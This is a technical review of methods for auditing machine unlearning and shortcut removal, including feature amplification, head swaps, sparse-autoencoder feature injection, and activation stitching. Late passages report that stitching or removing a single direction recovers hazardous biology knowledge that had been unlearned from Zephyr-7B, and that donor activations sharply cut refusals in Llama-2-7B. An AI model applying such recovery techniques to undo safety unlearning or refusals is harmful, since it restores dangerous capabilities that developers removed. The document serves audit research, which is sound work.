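Suppose an invented encoder has two features. The first is positive for landbirds and negative for waterbirds. The second is positive for water backgrounds and negative for land. A landbird on water has the features h = (1, 0.8), the mean of all landbirds is μ = (1, 0), and the shortcut direction is (0, 1). At its usual setting, ART triples the image's distance from its class mean along the shortcut direction and leaves the first feature unchanged, so the features become h' = (1, 2.4).

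Now attach two different heads. Each computes one score, and a positive score means "landbird".

| Head | Landbird on water: before → after | Landbird on land: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 1.2 → −0.4 | 2.8 → 4.4 |
| (2, 0) | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |

Both heads classify both birds correctly before the test. Afterwards, the (2, −1) head classifies the landbird on water as a waterbird, while the (2, 0) head's scores do not change. A background probe would score the same with either head because the encoder is the same.

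Real networks also change their behaviour when only the head changes. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ordinary ImageNet network on images whose shape suggests one object and whose texture suggests another. The network classified 21.4% of them by shape. After they retrained only its last layer on images with altered textures, it classified 34.0% by shape, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. *SpurAudio* (2026) compares types of head on sound recordings with misleading background noise. The encoders tested represented the background mostly in the length of the feature vector and the foreground sound mostly in its direction. Heads that use plain dot products, which depend on length, therefore relied on the background more than heads that compare only directions.

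### The procedure

ART needs a set of audit images with both the label and the attribute marked. It then takes four steps:

1. **Find.** For each class separately, estimate the direction in which the features change with the attribute. The line from the mean of landbirds on land to the mean of landbirds on water is a simple example. Before this estimate, ART removes a share ρ of the variation along the label direction, which separates the classes across the whole dataset. If u is a unit vector in that direction, this amounts to replacing h with h − ρ(u · h)u. The default ρ is 0.5.
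2. **Gate.** Discard directions that are weak or that too little data supports.
3. **Restore.** Compute h' = h + β·P(h − μ), where μ is the mean of the image's true class and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the retained directions. With β = 0 nothing changes. With the default β = 2, the residual along the shortcut direction triples.
4. **Measure.** Pass h' through the model's own head and record how far worst-group accuracy (WGA) falls and how far the conflict shortcut rate (CSR) rises.

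With two classes and one unit direction v, the effect on the score is easy to write down. If w is the difference between the head's two rows of weights, then

new score = old score + β(w · v)(v · (h − μ))

An image changes class if the head gives enough weight to the shortcut direction, the image lies far enough from its class mean along that direction, and its old score was close enough to zero. For the landbird on water, the new score is 1.2 − 0.8β, which crosses zero at β = 1.5, so the same model would pass at β = 1 and fail at β = 2.

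Whether a shortcut counts as restorable therefore depends on the strength, β. On CelebA, the average WGA drop rose from 4.2 points at β = 0.25 to 32.2 at β = 2. Lu and Ji describe β = 2 as a stress test and chose it because it makes differences between models easy to see.

By the formula, ART triples the background's existing average influence on the score when v runs between the two background means of a class. In the example, the (2, −1) head scores landbirds 1.6 points lower on water than on land, and amplification widens that gap to 4.8 points. ART cannot create an influence where w · v is zero.

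### Unlearning methods adapted to associations

Lu and Ji tested nine ResNet-50 models on each of Waterbirds, CelebA and SpuCoDogs, with five training runs per model. The nine were the untreated model, the one retrained on balanced groups, and one each from GroupDRO, DFR, JTT and their four adapted unlearning methods.

The adaptation is necessary because a shortcut has no natural forget set. Kurmanji and colleagues, for example, train SCRUB by minimising

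α · (divergence from the original model on the retain set) + γ · (ordinary loss on the retain set) − (divergence from the original model on the forget set)

These terms conflict and make training oscillate, so SCRUB alternates between passes over the forget and retain sets and finishes with extra passes over the retain set. If the forget set consisted of waterbirds on water, this objective would damage the model's ability to recognise waterbirds. The adapted versions therefore target the attribute within each class.

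They made little progress, since probe accuracy within each class barely changed. This may be because training can make an encoder's representations defeat the particular attribute predictor used during training, while a newly trained probe can still recover the same information from elsewhere in them.

### Which models lose accuracy

The table gives the WGA drop and the CSR gain at β = 2, both in percentage points. Standard deviations are mostly between 2 and 6 points.

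| Model | Waterbirds: drop / gain | CelebA: drop / gain | SpuCoDogs: drop / gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated (ERM) | 7.3 / 35.9 | 22.8 / 17.2 | 31.4 / 32.0 |
| Balanced retraining | 3.0 / −7.0 | 2.7 / 9.8 | 2.2 / −10.0 |
| GroupDRO | 8.7 / 17.6 | 23.7 / 12.3 | 10.8 / −4.3 |
| DFR | 9.2 / 38.2 | 24.5 / 15.6 | 11.4 / 15.6 |
| JTT | 7.1 / 18.0 | 26.8 / 18.4 | 11.4 / 11.3 |
| A-NegGrad+ | 28.2 / 37.0 | 35.7 / 19.0 | 36.2 / 34.4 |
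| A-SCRUB | 19.9 / 38.4 | 32.8 / 19.8 | 45.8 / 44.4 |
| A-SalUn | 12.8 / 39.4 | 28.9 / 17.7 | 44.4 / 40.3 |
| A-SSD | 20.1 / 42.6 | 47.8 / 21.4 | 21.0 / 20.5 |

Balanced retraining gives the most stable models, and amplifying the background reduces their shortcut errors on Waterbirds and SpuCoDogs. The adapted unlearning methods are generally the most vulnerable, and the debiasing methods usually fall in between. The difference between these two groups is largest on SpuCoDogs, where the debiasing methods GroupDRO, DFR and JTT lose about 11 points and the adapted unlearning methods A-SCRUB and A-SalUn lose about 45.

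The differences on CelebA are smaller when measured against the balanced reference model, whose CSR also rises, by 9.8 points. GroupDRO's CSR rises by 12.3 points, and the 2.5-point gap is within the variation between runs.

Amplification also strongly affects untreated models, from which nothing has been removed, so ART does not restore a model's earlier behaviour. On CelebA, A-NegGrad+ makes more shortcut errors after amplification than the untreated model does in normal use, with a CSR of 36.4% compared with 13.6%. The fair comparison is with the untreated model under the same amplification, which has a CSR of 30.8%.

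### Absolute and relative drops

The untreated Waterbirds model starts at 11.8% worst-group accuracy, so it can lose at most 11.8 points. Its drop of 7.3 points looks small only because of this limit. Dividing the drop by the starting accuracy corrects for this.

| Waterbirds model | WGA before | WGA after | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 11.8% | 4.5% | 62% |
| Balanced retraining | 50.3% | 47.3% | 6% |
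| GroupDRO | 64.0% | 55.3% | 14% |
| DFR | 81.3% | 72.1% | 11% |
| A-NegGrad+ | 38.9% | 10.7% | 72% |

GroupDRO loses more points than the untreated model but a much smaller share of its accuracy. Comparing relative drops can also reverse the conclusion about a treatment. On CelebA, A-NegGrad+ loses 44% of its starting accuracy (35.7 points from 81.8%), while the untreated model loses 62% (22.8 points from 36.7%). The point drops alone would suggest that the treatment made the shortcut easier to restore.

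On Waterbirds, A-NegGrad+ already mislabels 49.6% of the conflicting images before any amplification. It had not suppressed the shortcut very well, so it is unclear what ART restores there, and its failure under ART is less surprising than on CelebA or SpuCoDogs, where its WGA was above 70%.

CSR needs careful interpretation on CelebA. Based on Kirichenko and colleagues' group shares, about 24% of the women in the training data have blond hair, compared with about 2% of the men. Blond hair is more common among women, but most women are not blond. Lu and Ji still count every non-blond woman as a conflicting example. Because these women far outnumber the blond men, CSR on CelebA mostly measures how often the model classifies a non-blond woman as blond.

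### Figures that cannot both be right

WGA cannot exceed 100 − CSR, before or after amplification, but the figures listed for DFR on Waterbirds violate this bound. CSR rises by 38.2 points, so even if it had started at zero, the amplified model would mislabel at least 38.2% of the conflicting images. Its WGA could then be at most 61.8%, yet the listed drop leaves WGA at 72.1%.

Variation between runs cannot explain this discrepancy, so either at least one of the published figures is wrong or the two measures come from different images or models. If the CSR gain is right, DFR loses at least 19.5 points of WGA and should be grouped with the vulnerable models. If the WGA figures are right, the CSR gain is at most 27.9 points.

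JTT's figures on SpuCoDogs violate the bound both before and after amplification. Its WGA falls from 83.0% to 71.6%, and its CSR rises from 31.7% to 43.0%, at which WGA can be at most 57.0%. WGA exceeds the bound by 14.7 points before amplification and 14.6 after. Because the excess hardly changes, the error is more likely to be in a starting value than in the measured changes. The figures for A-NegGrad+ satisfy the bound on all three datasets, both before and after amplification.

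### Reading the probe and the restoration together

Lu and Ji plot each treated model by its probe accuracy and its WGA drop, with guide lines at 70% and 15 points.

| Probe accuracy | WGA drop | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Deletion |
| High | Low | Decoupling |
| High | High | Restorable shortcut |
| Low | High | The probe may have missed the association |

Lu and Ji offer the plot as a qualitative guide, not a decision rule. Most models have high probe accuracy, so the plot gives little evidence of deletion. They place DFR and GroupDRO closer to decoupling in several settings, and often place the four adapted methods in the restorable region.

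Whether a shortcut counts as decoupled depends at least as much on the dataset as on the method. All seven treated models, including DFR and GroupDRO, lose more than 15 points of WGA on CelebA. The verdict also depends on using WGA for the vertical axis. On Waterbirds, A-SalUn loses 12.8 points of WGA and would count as decoupled, yet its CSR gain of 39.4 points is the second largest on that dataset. DFR counts as decoupled on Waterbirds because of the WGA figure that conflicts with its CSR. An auditor who uses this scheme should require both a small WGA loss and a small CSR gain before calling a shortcut decoupled.

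### Controls and ablations

Any large enough disturbance of the features could lower accuracy. To test whether this explained the drop, Lu and Ji repeated the operation with directions unrelated to the shortcut. The table shows the average WGA drop, with the largest drop for any model in brackets.

| Direction amplified | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 16.5 (28.2) | 32.2 (47.8) | 28.3 (45.8) |
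| From shuffled attribute labels | 0.6 (2.2) | 1.2 (2.8) | 0.3 (3.2) |
| Random direction | 0.0 (0.3) | 0.1 (0.6) | 0.1 (0.6) |
| Random matched subspace | −0.1 (0.5) | 0.2 (1.1) | −0.1 (0.4) |

The random directions are a weak control because, in a space of 2,048 dimensions, each contains on average only 1/2,048 of a residual's squared length, so tripling that part barely moves the features. The shuffled labels are a better control because they go through the same estimation, but they too will usually give a direction that contains little of the residual. A stricter control would use a direction with as much variation and as much weight in the head as the real one but no relation to the attribute.

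Lu and Ji's ablations come closer to that. Each cell gives the average WGA drop and CSR gain.

| Variant | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ART | 16.5 / 35.5 | 32.2 / 17.6 | 28.3 / 25.2 |
| One attribute direction for all classes | 11.5 / 20.0 | 20.5 / 8.5 | 15.0 / 11.5 |
| Label direction | 18.0 / 2.5 | 24.0 / 1.5 | 28.0 / −1.0 |
| No gate | 21.0 / 29.0 | 36.0 / 16.0 | 30.0 / 20.0 |
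| Predicted labels in place of true ones | 13.2 / 23.0 | 25.5 / 12.0 | 18.5 / 14.5 |

(The stated averages leave out the untreated and balanced models. The standard ART figures match the individual results only if JTT is left out as well, which raises the average WGA drops by 0.8 to 2.4 points.)

Amplifying the label direction lowers WGA about as much as ART does on two of the datasets but hardly changes CSR. A WGA drop alone is therefore poor evidence that a shortcut has returned, and the main evidence is the rise in CSR. Removing the gate has a similar but weaker effect, in that WGA falls further but fewer of the added errors follow the shortcut.

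Standard ART uses each image's true label to choose the class mean and the direction, but that label would not be known for a new photograph. The last variant uses the model's predictions instead, so some misclassified images get the wrong class's direction. The average WGA drop is then 65% to 80% as large as with true labels, so the effect does not require them, though they make it larger.

### How much of the label direction to remove

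The choice of ρ affects the results more than any of these variants, and can make the treated models look badly vulnerable or almost safe. On CelebA, the average WGA drop is 38.7 points when ART removes none of the label direction, 32.2 at the default ρ = 0.5, and 1.9 at ρ = 1.

A head aligned with the class means, as neural collapse predicts, would produce this pattern even if it relied heavily on the shortcut. If the bird and background match in 95% of the training images in the two-feature example, the landbirds have mean (1, −0.72) and the waterbirds (−1, 0.72), so the label direction itself tilts towards the background. A head aligned with those means, (2, −1.44), gives a landbird on land a score of 3.15 and a landbird on water only 0.85.

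We now run ART at β = 2 on the landbird on water. If the audit images have balanced backgrounds, the class mean for the test is again (1, 0).

| ρ | Estimated shortcut direction | Score after ART | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | −1.46 | Waterbird |
| 0.5 | (0.27, 0.96) | −0.44 | Waterbird |
| 1 | (0.58, 0.81) | 0.85 | Landbird |

At ρ = 1 the estimated direction is perpendicular to the label direction. The head points along the label direction, so w · v is zero and amplification cannot change the score. The model uses the background just as much in all three rows. The geometry therefore guarantees a small drop at ρ = 1 for such a head, so the drop is not evidence of successful unlearning.

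Removing nothing has the opposite risk. If estimation errors tilt the shortcut direction to (−0.6, 0.8), ART moves the landbird on water to (0.23, 1.82), and its score under the harmless head (2, 0) falls from 2 to 0.46. The head ignores the background, but the tilted direction has carried background information into the feature the head uses. Lu and Ji call this kind of problem leakage from the label direction, and they chose ρ = 0.5 as a compromise between limiting it and preserving the shortcut signal.

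The label-direction ablation is the best evidence offered against the worry that ART merely pushes images across the class boundary. If ART did only that, amplifying the label direction should produce the same errors, but it raises CSR by at most 2.5 points, compared with 17.6 to 35.5 for ART. This is good evidence that ART sorts images by their background. The ablation does not identify the right ρ, because the size of the effect still depends on how much of the head's own direction remains in the estimate. The balanced model's small WGA drops at the default setting suggest that leakage is limited there. An auditor could strengthen the case by plotting the results for the treated, untreated and balanced models over the whole range of ρ.

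### Date stamps on skin lesions

Lu and Ji also tried a task with more than two classes, using photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC2019 dataset. They added date stamps to training images, more often to melanomas than to other lesions, so that a stamp became a shortcut for "melanoma". They ran every test image with and without a stamp and counted how often stamped images of other lesions were classified as melanoma.

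The advantage of this design over Waterbirds is that the two versions of an image differ only in the stamp, so any change in the prediction must come from the stamp.

Balanced retraining was again largely stable under ART. DFR had the largest WGA drop, at 31.8 points, followed by A-SSD at 17.9. GroupDRO and A-NegGrad+ mainly produced more false melanoma predictions, and A-SCRUB and A-SalUn had smaller increases. DFR was among the less vulnerable methods on SpuCoDogs, so its result here is another reason to limit conclusions to the particular model and dataset tested.

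### Retraining the head on restored features

If the weakness lies in the head, retraining it might fix the problem. Lu and Ji froze the encoders of the A-NegGrad+ models and retrained the last layer on a mixture of normal and ART-amplified features.

| Dataset | Head | WGA, normal features | CSR: normal → amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | A-NegGrad+ | 38.9% | 49.6% → 86.5% |
| Waterbirds | Retrained | 52.8% | 28.5% → 23.3% |
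| CelebA | A-NegGrad+ | 81.8% | 17.4% → 36.4% |
| CelebA | Retrained | 50.6% | 12.3% → 6.1% |
| SpuCoDogs | A-NegGrad+ | 70.6% | 26.8% → 61.2% |
| SpuCoDogs | Retrained | 79.2% | 20.6% → 24.8% |

The vulnerability mostly disappears, and on Waterbirds and SpuCoDogs the model also improves in normal use. Lu and Ji interpret this as decoupling, since the encoder has not changed and the background is as readable as before.

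On CelebA, the retrained head loses 31 points of worst-group accuracy on normal images. It does much better on amplified features (71.1%) than on normal ones (50.6%), although only the normal ones occur in use, so it seems to have overcorrected. CSR does not reflect this loss at all and even improves, from 17.4% to 12.3%, probably because so few of the conflicting images show blond men.

Lu and Ji also tested the new head on the same intervention they used to train it, amplifying features in the ART directions. Success shows that a head can learn to resist a known intervention. Testing it with a different direction or a new set of audit images would show how far that resistance extends.

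### How strong the models were to begin with

ART's result depends on how far each image is from the decision boundary, so the quality of the starting models matters. Lu and Ji's Waterbirds models are weaker than most. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) trained only new heads on frozen ResNet-50 features. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the usual methods as baselines for their own method.

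| Waterbirds WGA | Lu and Ji | Octadion and colleagues, head only | Liu, Liu and colleagues | Kirichenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8% | 51.0% | 64.9% | 74.9% |
| GroupDRO | 64.0% | 65.4% | 87.2% | 91.4% |
| DFR | 81.3% | 81.2% | 89.7% | 92.9% |

Lu and Ji's figures for GroupDRO and DFR almost match those of Octadion and colleagues, who used a deliberately simple training setup and warn that their numbers are not directly comparable with published ones. But the untreated model's figure is 11.8%, about 40 points below the next-lowest, which makes every treatment on Waterbirds look like a large improvement.

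High published figures also deserve some suspicion. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained and tested a network on images of the birds with the backgrounds removed, and its WGA was 85.6%. Several debiasing methods scored higher on the full images, which the team takes as a possible sign that researchers have tuned their methods to this benchmark.

On CelebA, Lu and Ji appear to have used about a tenth of the usual training data. They list 7,162 non-blond women, a group that makes up 44% of the standard training set. If the proportions are the same, their whole set would contain about 16,000 images. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports 66,874 non-blond men alone in the standard set. Lu and Ji's set has only 138 blond men, so a network trained on it has less chance to learn what blond hair looks like on a man.

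The comparison between models that Lu and Ji trained in the same way still holds, but this limits how far the numbers apply to other models. Conflicting images probably lie farther from the boundary in a GroupDRO model that starts at 91% than in one that starts at 64%, and nobody has yet reported how a model that starts that high performs under ART.

### What a small drop leaves open

Lu and Ji state that a small drop means only that this intervention does not easily restore the shortcut. ART looks for linear directions within each class. If the background affects the features along a curve, or in combination with something else such as the bird's size, a linear direction can miss most of that effect.

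A shortcut can also be spread over several directions. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, studied models that score an image for named concepts and then classify it with a linear layer. In one Waterbirds model, people removed background concepts such as "beach", "harbor" and "forest". When the linear layer was retrained on the same skewed data, "water" and "bamboo" replaced them among the most important concepts, and worst-group accuracy rose only from 25.8% to 33.2%. Amplifying the "beach" direction with ART in such a model would reveal little, even though the head still used the background through other concepts.

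ART needs labelled attributes, so it works only for shortcuts that the auditor already suspects. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) is designed to find unknown ones. Like ART, it freezes the encoder and the head, but it needs no attribute labels. It searches for features shared by images of different classes that the model assigns to the same class, assuming that these features misled the model. An auditor could use it to list candidate shortcuts, label those attributes by hand, and then run ART on each.

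ART also acts only on the last layer before the head. A treatment may have disrupted an earlier layer, so that only a weak signal about the background reaches the final features. Tripling that signal may change no predictions, even if the later layers could still use the background fully if the earlier layer were restored.

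## Putting parts of the original model back

An auditor who still has the original model can swap parts between it and the treated model. ART doesn't need the original model, but it reaches only the last layer before the head, while swapping can reach any layer. The auditor has to account for what the swapped-in part contributes, because the original model can still recognise the forgotten class, and a part taken from it may bring back information that the treated model has lost.

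### The original head on the treated encoder

The simplest transplant keeps the treated encoder φₜ and attaches the original head, W and b, so the scores become Wφₜ(x) + b. If the treatment changed only the head, this swap restores the original model exactly, and forget accuracy returns to its original value. This is the case for the BiasShift baseline from Zheng and colleagues, head distillation, and the head-only methods that Gao and colleagues ran.

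If the encoder changed as well, high forget accuracy after the swap is strong evidence that information survived. The original head receives only the treated features, so any information that identifies a picture as an airplane must have passed through the treated encoder. Low forget accuracy is much weaker evidence of deletion, because the features may still contain the information in a form the original head can't use.

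Suppose a treatment rotates every feature vector in the earlier three-class example by 90 degrees, and the auditor then attaches the original head, whose rows are μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃.

| True class | Rotated features | Scores for classes 1, 2, 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0, 0.87, −0.87 | 2 |
| 2 | (−0.87, −0.5) | −0.87, 0, 0.87 | 3 |
| 3 | (0.87, −0.5) | 0.87, −0.87, 0 | 1 |

The original head misclassifies every image after the features are rotated by 90 degrees, even though the rotation removes no information from the features. A new head whose rows are rotated in the same way classifies every image correctly, because rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged.

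An auditor should report both retain accuracy and forget accuracy, because both collapse when this problem occurs. If the original head still classifies the retained classes correctly but not the forgotten one, the treatment has moved the forgotten class's features relative to the others, and a new head may still be able to classify them. Jung and colleagues fitted a linear map from treated features back to original ones, which is in effect a head swap with a correction for such movements.

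Audits of class unlearning usually train a new head and seldom report results with the original head put back. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025), which introduced the DELETE method, reports a similar experiment that freezes the original linear head and lets each method train only the encoder. Boundary Expand's overall performance dropped sharply under this restriction, which the paper takes as a sign that such methods work mainly through the classifier. Freezing the head rules out tricks like BiasShift, but an encoder can still pass the test by pushing the forgotten class across the old boundaries, where a new head might recognise it just as easily.

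### Restoring class-specific features

Jang and colleagues transplant a small set of features in the middle of the network. Their models are vision transformers (ViT-B/16), which cut an image into patches and pass a vector of 768 numbers for each patch through twelve layers. To find the part of these vectors that belongs to one class, they use a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that translates a vector h into a list of feature values z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from the list. Leaving out constants,

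z = TopK(Eh), h ≈ Dz

where E and D are learned matrices and TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero. Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to something fairly specific. K is 16 for CIFAR-10 and 32 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Although the paper describes sparse autoencoders as having more features than inputs, the code that Jang and colleagues released uses 768 of each, which may limit how finely it separates concepts.

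The classes to forget are birds in CIFAR-10 and gas pumps in ImageNette. The test has five steps:

1. Record which features respond to which classes, and discard any that are always or never active.
2. Score the remaining features by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how often the class is present when the feature is active) and recall (how often the feature is active when the class is present). Keep the top 20 for CIFAR-10 and the top 40 for ImageNette.
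3. Pair the original model's features with the treated model's, in case unlearning has changed their order. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one matching.
4. Run the same image through both models up to layer 8, 9 or 10, and change each chosen feature in the treated model to treated + α(original − treated), with α = 10.
5. Decode the result and let the treated model's own remaining layers classify it.

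Jang and colleagues checked their choice of features by switching them off. Accuracy on the class fell by 83 to 99 points, while accuracy on the other classes changed by at most about half a point. So at these layers, a few dozen features carry nearly everything the model uses to recognise the class.

The coefficient of 10 makes this a strong intervention. With α = 1, each chosen feature would take its value in the original model. If a feature is 2 in the original and 0.5 in the treated model, α = 10 sets it to 15.5, almost eight times the original value.

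The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class before and after the intervention. "Retrained" means trained again without that class, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K. AdvNegGrad is closely related to NegGrad+, CF-k fine-tunes only the last k layers on retained data, and L1-sparse pushes many weights to zero.

| Method | Birds: before | Birds: layer 8 / 9 / 10 | Gas pumps: before | Gas pumps: layer 8 / 9 / 10 |
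|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 95.7 / 99.6 / 99.4% | 0.0% | 43.4 / 84.8 / 99.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 45.9 / 51.3 / 94.0% | 0.0% | 0.7 / 0.7 / 84.7% |
| AdvNegGrad | 0.0% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 0.0% | 1.0 / 21.1 / 82.0% |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 0.0% | 4.3 / 82.8 / 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 0.0% | 0.3 / 0.5 / 95.9% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 63.3 / 72.8 / 96.3% | 0.0% | 33.2 / 97.1 / 100% |
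| L1-sparse | 0.0% | 97.6 / 99.1 / 99.4% | 0.0% | 84.7 / 91.2 / 96.9% |
| UNSIR | 0.0% | 38.5 / 86.7 / 86.7% | 0.0% | 20.8 / 51.6 / 82.3% |
| SSD | 1.3% | 2.2 / 26.4 / 48.3% | 0.0% | 13.6 / 21.6 / 38.6% |
| CF-k | 12.2% | 0.1 / 0.9 / 27.2% | 0.7% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.2% |
| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0.5 / 0.6 / 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.9 / 7.4 / 1.2% |
| EU-k (layer reset) | 0.0% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0% |

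The same eight methods, including retraining, exceed 80% at some layer on both datasets. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class. They say EU-k deletes it effectively, and they report much lower restoration for SSD, CF-k and Bad-T.

They also suggest that class information concentrates in layers 8 and 9 for CIFAR-10 and in layers 9 and 10 for the harder ImageNette. But restored accuracy mostly rises with depth on both datasets, and a simpler explanation may be that injected features survive better when fewer treated layers come after them.

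### When zero restoration means nothing changed

If a feature has the same value in both models, the difference in step 4's formula is zero and no α can change the feature. BiasShift leaves every layer of the encoder unchanged, so the test would insert nothing and forget accuracy would stay at zero. An auditor would conclude that the information had been deleted, although the encoder is intact.

This casts doubt on the result for EU-k, which resets the last k layers and freezes the rest. If the injection layer is in the frozen part, the chosen features already match the original's, and 0% shows only that the new layers above cannot turn them into the right answer. If it is in the reset part, the original features may no longer fit the new layers above, just as the rotated features did not fit the old head. In either case, 0% would not establish that the class has gone from every layer, which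 is how Jang and colleagues define deletion.

The intervention can also lower accuracy. At layer 8, bird accuracy fell from 9.5% to 0.5% after Bad-T and from 12.2% to 0.1% after CF-k. Some of that loss may come from rebuilding the vectors out of only 16 active features. Running the test with α = 0 would measure how much, and reporting the average difference between the two models' features would show whether the test had inserted anything.

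### Activation stitching in language models

A language model passes a vector for each token of text through a stack of blocks. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) replaced all of the treated model's vectors at a chosen layer with the original model's vectors for the same text, then ran the treated model's remaining blocks. This is the same as running the original's blocks up to that layer and the treated model's blocks after it, and it needs no training.

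Three versions of the model Zephyr-7B, from which unlearning methods had removed hazardous biological knowledge, were tested on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test. Guessing scores 25%, and the original model scores 65.0%.

| Unlearning method | Blocks changed | Accuracy before stitching | Accuracy after stitching |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 6–8 | 30.3% | 63.2% at layer 6 |
| ELM | 5–8 | 24.2% | 62.5% at layer 7 |
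| SimNPO | All | 46.0% | 65.4% at layer 14 |

With RMU, accuracy recovered abruptly. A stitch at layer 6 brought it almost to the original model's level, even though the edited blocks 7 and 8 still ran afterwards. With ELM, accuracy recovered gradually as the stitch moved through the edited blocks, and with SimNPO it reached the original's level between layers 11 and 13. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed little with any of the three methods.

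Because RMU never changed blocks 1 to 5, stitching at layer 6 is the same as restoring only block 6's original weights. Sharma and Trivedi also restored the other blocks one at a time and got 62% accuracy with block 7 and 47% with block 8. RMU's effect therefore depends on its edited blocks working together, and restoring one of them undoes much of it. For ELM, restoring two neighbouring blocks raised accuracy to 60% or 64%. For SimNPO, the best single block gave 55%, and restoring four or eight neighbouring blocks gave up to 62% and 64% respectively. The contrast between abrupt and gradual recovery therefore indicates how each method spreads its changes over the network, but it is a poor measure of how much knowledge each method removed.

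The researchers also stitched in the opposite direction, with treated blocks first and original blocks after them. This is a head swap in which the "head" can be a large part of the network. For SimNPO, the unlearning took full effect once blocks 1 to 16 came from the treated model, so the original model's later blocks could not recover the knowledge from the output of the treated blocks. As with any failed head swap, the knowledge could be missing, or it could be present in a form that the later blocks cannot use.

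### Does the original model supply the answer?

The main objection to restoring activations is that they come from a model that can still do the task. If the original model has already identified a bird in a picture, copying its bird features into another network may amount to copying the label.

Sharma and Trivedi tested whether the original model's activations carry the answer into the stitched RMU model. They gave both models the same question, but reordered the options for the original model so that the correct answer had a different letter. The stitched model gave the letter that was correct in the original model's version 60.6% of the time, and the letter that was correct in its own version 12.6% of the time. They conclude that the original model's activations do carry in the answer.

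That conclusion goes further than the control allows. A full stitch overwrites the treated model's activations at every token, so its later blocks have only the reordered question to work with. They would produce the reordered letter if the original had already found the answer by layer 6, but also if it had merely encoded the question properly and they found the answer themselves. Two other results are more useful:

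- Stitching only the last token, or the last five, left RMU at about 30%. The original has therefore not placed a ready-made answer at the end of the question by that layer.
- Sharma and Trivedi also tried to recover the knowledge without a donor. They took the RMU model's average activation on hazardous biology questions, subtracted its average on general questions, and removed the resulting direction at layer 7. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 48.9%, about half of the way back to the original's level. For ELM, the same operation at layer 6 raised accuracy from 24.1% to 39.4%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

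Since the removed direction came from the unlearned model alone, these gains are the best evidence that some of the knowledge had survived.

Jang and colleagues have no equivalent result for images, which leaves two possible explanations for what happened with their retrained model. After training without birds, it labelled none of them correctly, but the injection raised its accuracy on birds to between 95.7% and 99.6%. They attribute this to robust features from pretraining that retraining does not remove. That is plausible, since ImageNet-21K contains many birds and even encoders trained from scratch can separate classes they have never seen. But the 20 injected features might instead make almost any compatible network output "bird", whether or not it had represented birds beforehand.

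The retrained model's recovery is odd on either reading. Its head was never trained on an example labelled "bird", so training has only pushed that class's score down on images of the other nine classes. Features at several times their normal strength might produce a vector so unlike those nine classes that "bird" gets the highest score by default. Using noise of the same size instead would test this. Sharma and Trivedi ran such a control on Llama-2-7B, a chat model that refuses harmful requests. The original model's activations cut refusals from 97% to 28%, while refusals were at 98% with noise of the same size.

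Testing a recipient that has never encountered birds would separate the two explanations. An experimenter could pretrain one network on data without birds and make two copies, training one on all ten CIFAR-10 classes to serve as the donor and the other on the nine classes without birds. If the nine-class copy also reached 95% after the injection, a high score could not show that a treated model had kept any information about birds. If its score stayed low while the ordinary retrained model recovered, that would support the pretraining explanation. The copies need the same starting weights because features from unrelated networks might not line up, and that alone could make the injection fail.

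An easier control would inject the original model's features for a bird into the treated model while it processes a truck. If the answer became "bird", that would show that the injected features are enough to determine it. Jang and colleagues' results don't show whether this would happen, because their code changes only images of the forgotten class.

### Why the verdicts on Bad-T and SCRUB differ

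The Information Difference Index (IDI) is 1 for the original model and 0 for a retrained one. It is an independent check because calculating it does not involve inserting any part of the original model. Jeon and colleagues calculated it for one forgotten CIFAR-10 class in a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and in a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The last column repeats the range over layers 8 to 10 from Jang and colleagues, who also used a pretrained vision transformer.

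| Method | IDI, ResNet-18 | IDI, vision transformer | Restored bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-T | 1.014 | 0.997 | 0.0–0.6% |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.907 | 100% |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 1.066 | 63.3–96.3% |
| L1-sparse | 0.293 | −0.573 | 97.6–99.4% |
| EU-5 / EU-10 | 0.528 / −0.349 | 0.901 / 0.268 | 0.0% (k not matched) |

If we compare the restoration results only with ResNet-18, the tests contradict each other on both Bad-T and SCRUB. Bad-T appears to have deleted the class in one test and kept all of it in the other, and SCRUB shows the reverse.

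Most of the conflict over SCRUB comes from the difference in networks. On the vision transformer, SCRUB's IDI is 0.907, so by both tests the class is still there. Even the output test shows a problem, since the membership attack classifies 94.7% of the forgotten images as training images, compared with 5.0% for the retrained model. A favourable result for SCRUB on a small network trained from scratch therefore does not carry over to a large pretrained one. But on CIFAR-10, restoration is a poor measure of how far SCRUB is from retraining, because the retrained model scores almost as high. On ImageNette, SCRUB even scores far lower than the retrained model at layers 8 and 9.

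The difference in networks does not explain the conflict over Bad-T, because its IDI is close to 1 on both. The choice of layers cannot easily explain it either. Jeon and colleagues measured the last three blocks of the vision transformer, which compute their features from the earlier blocks. If the last blocks can still distinguish the forgotten class, the information must have passed through layers 8 and 9.

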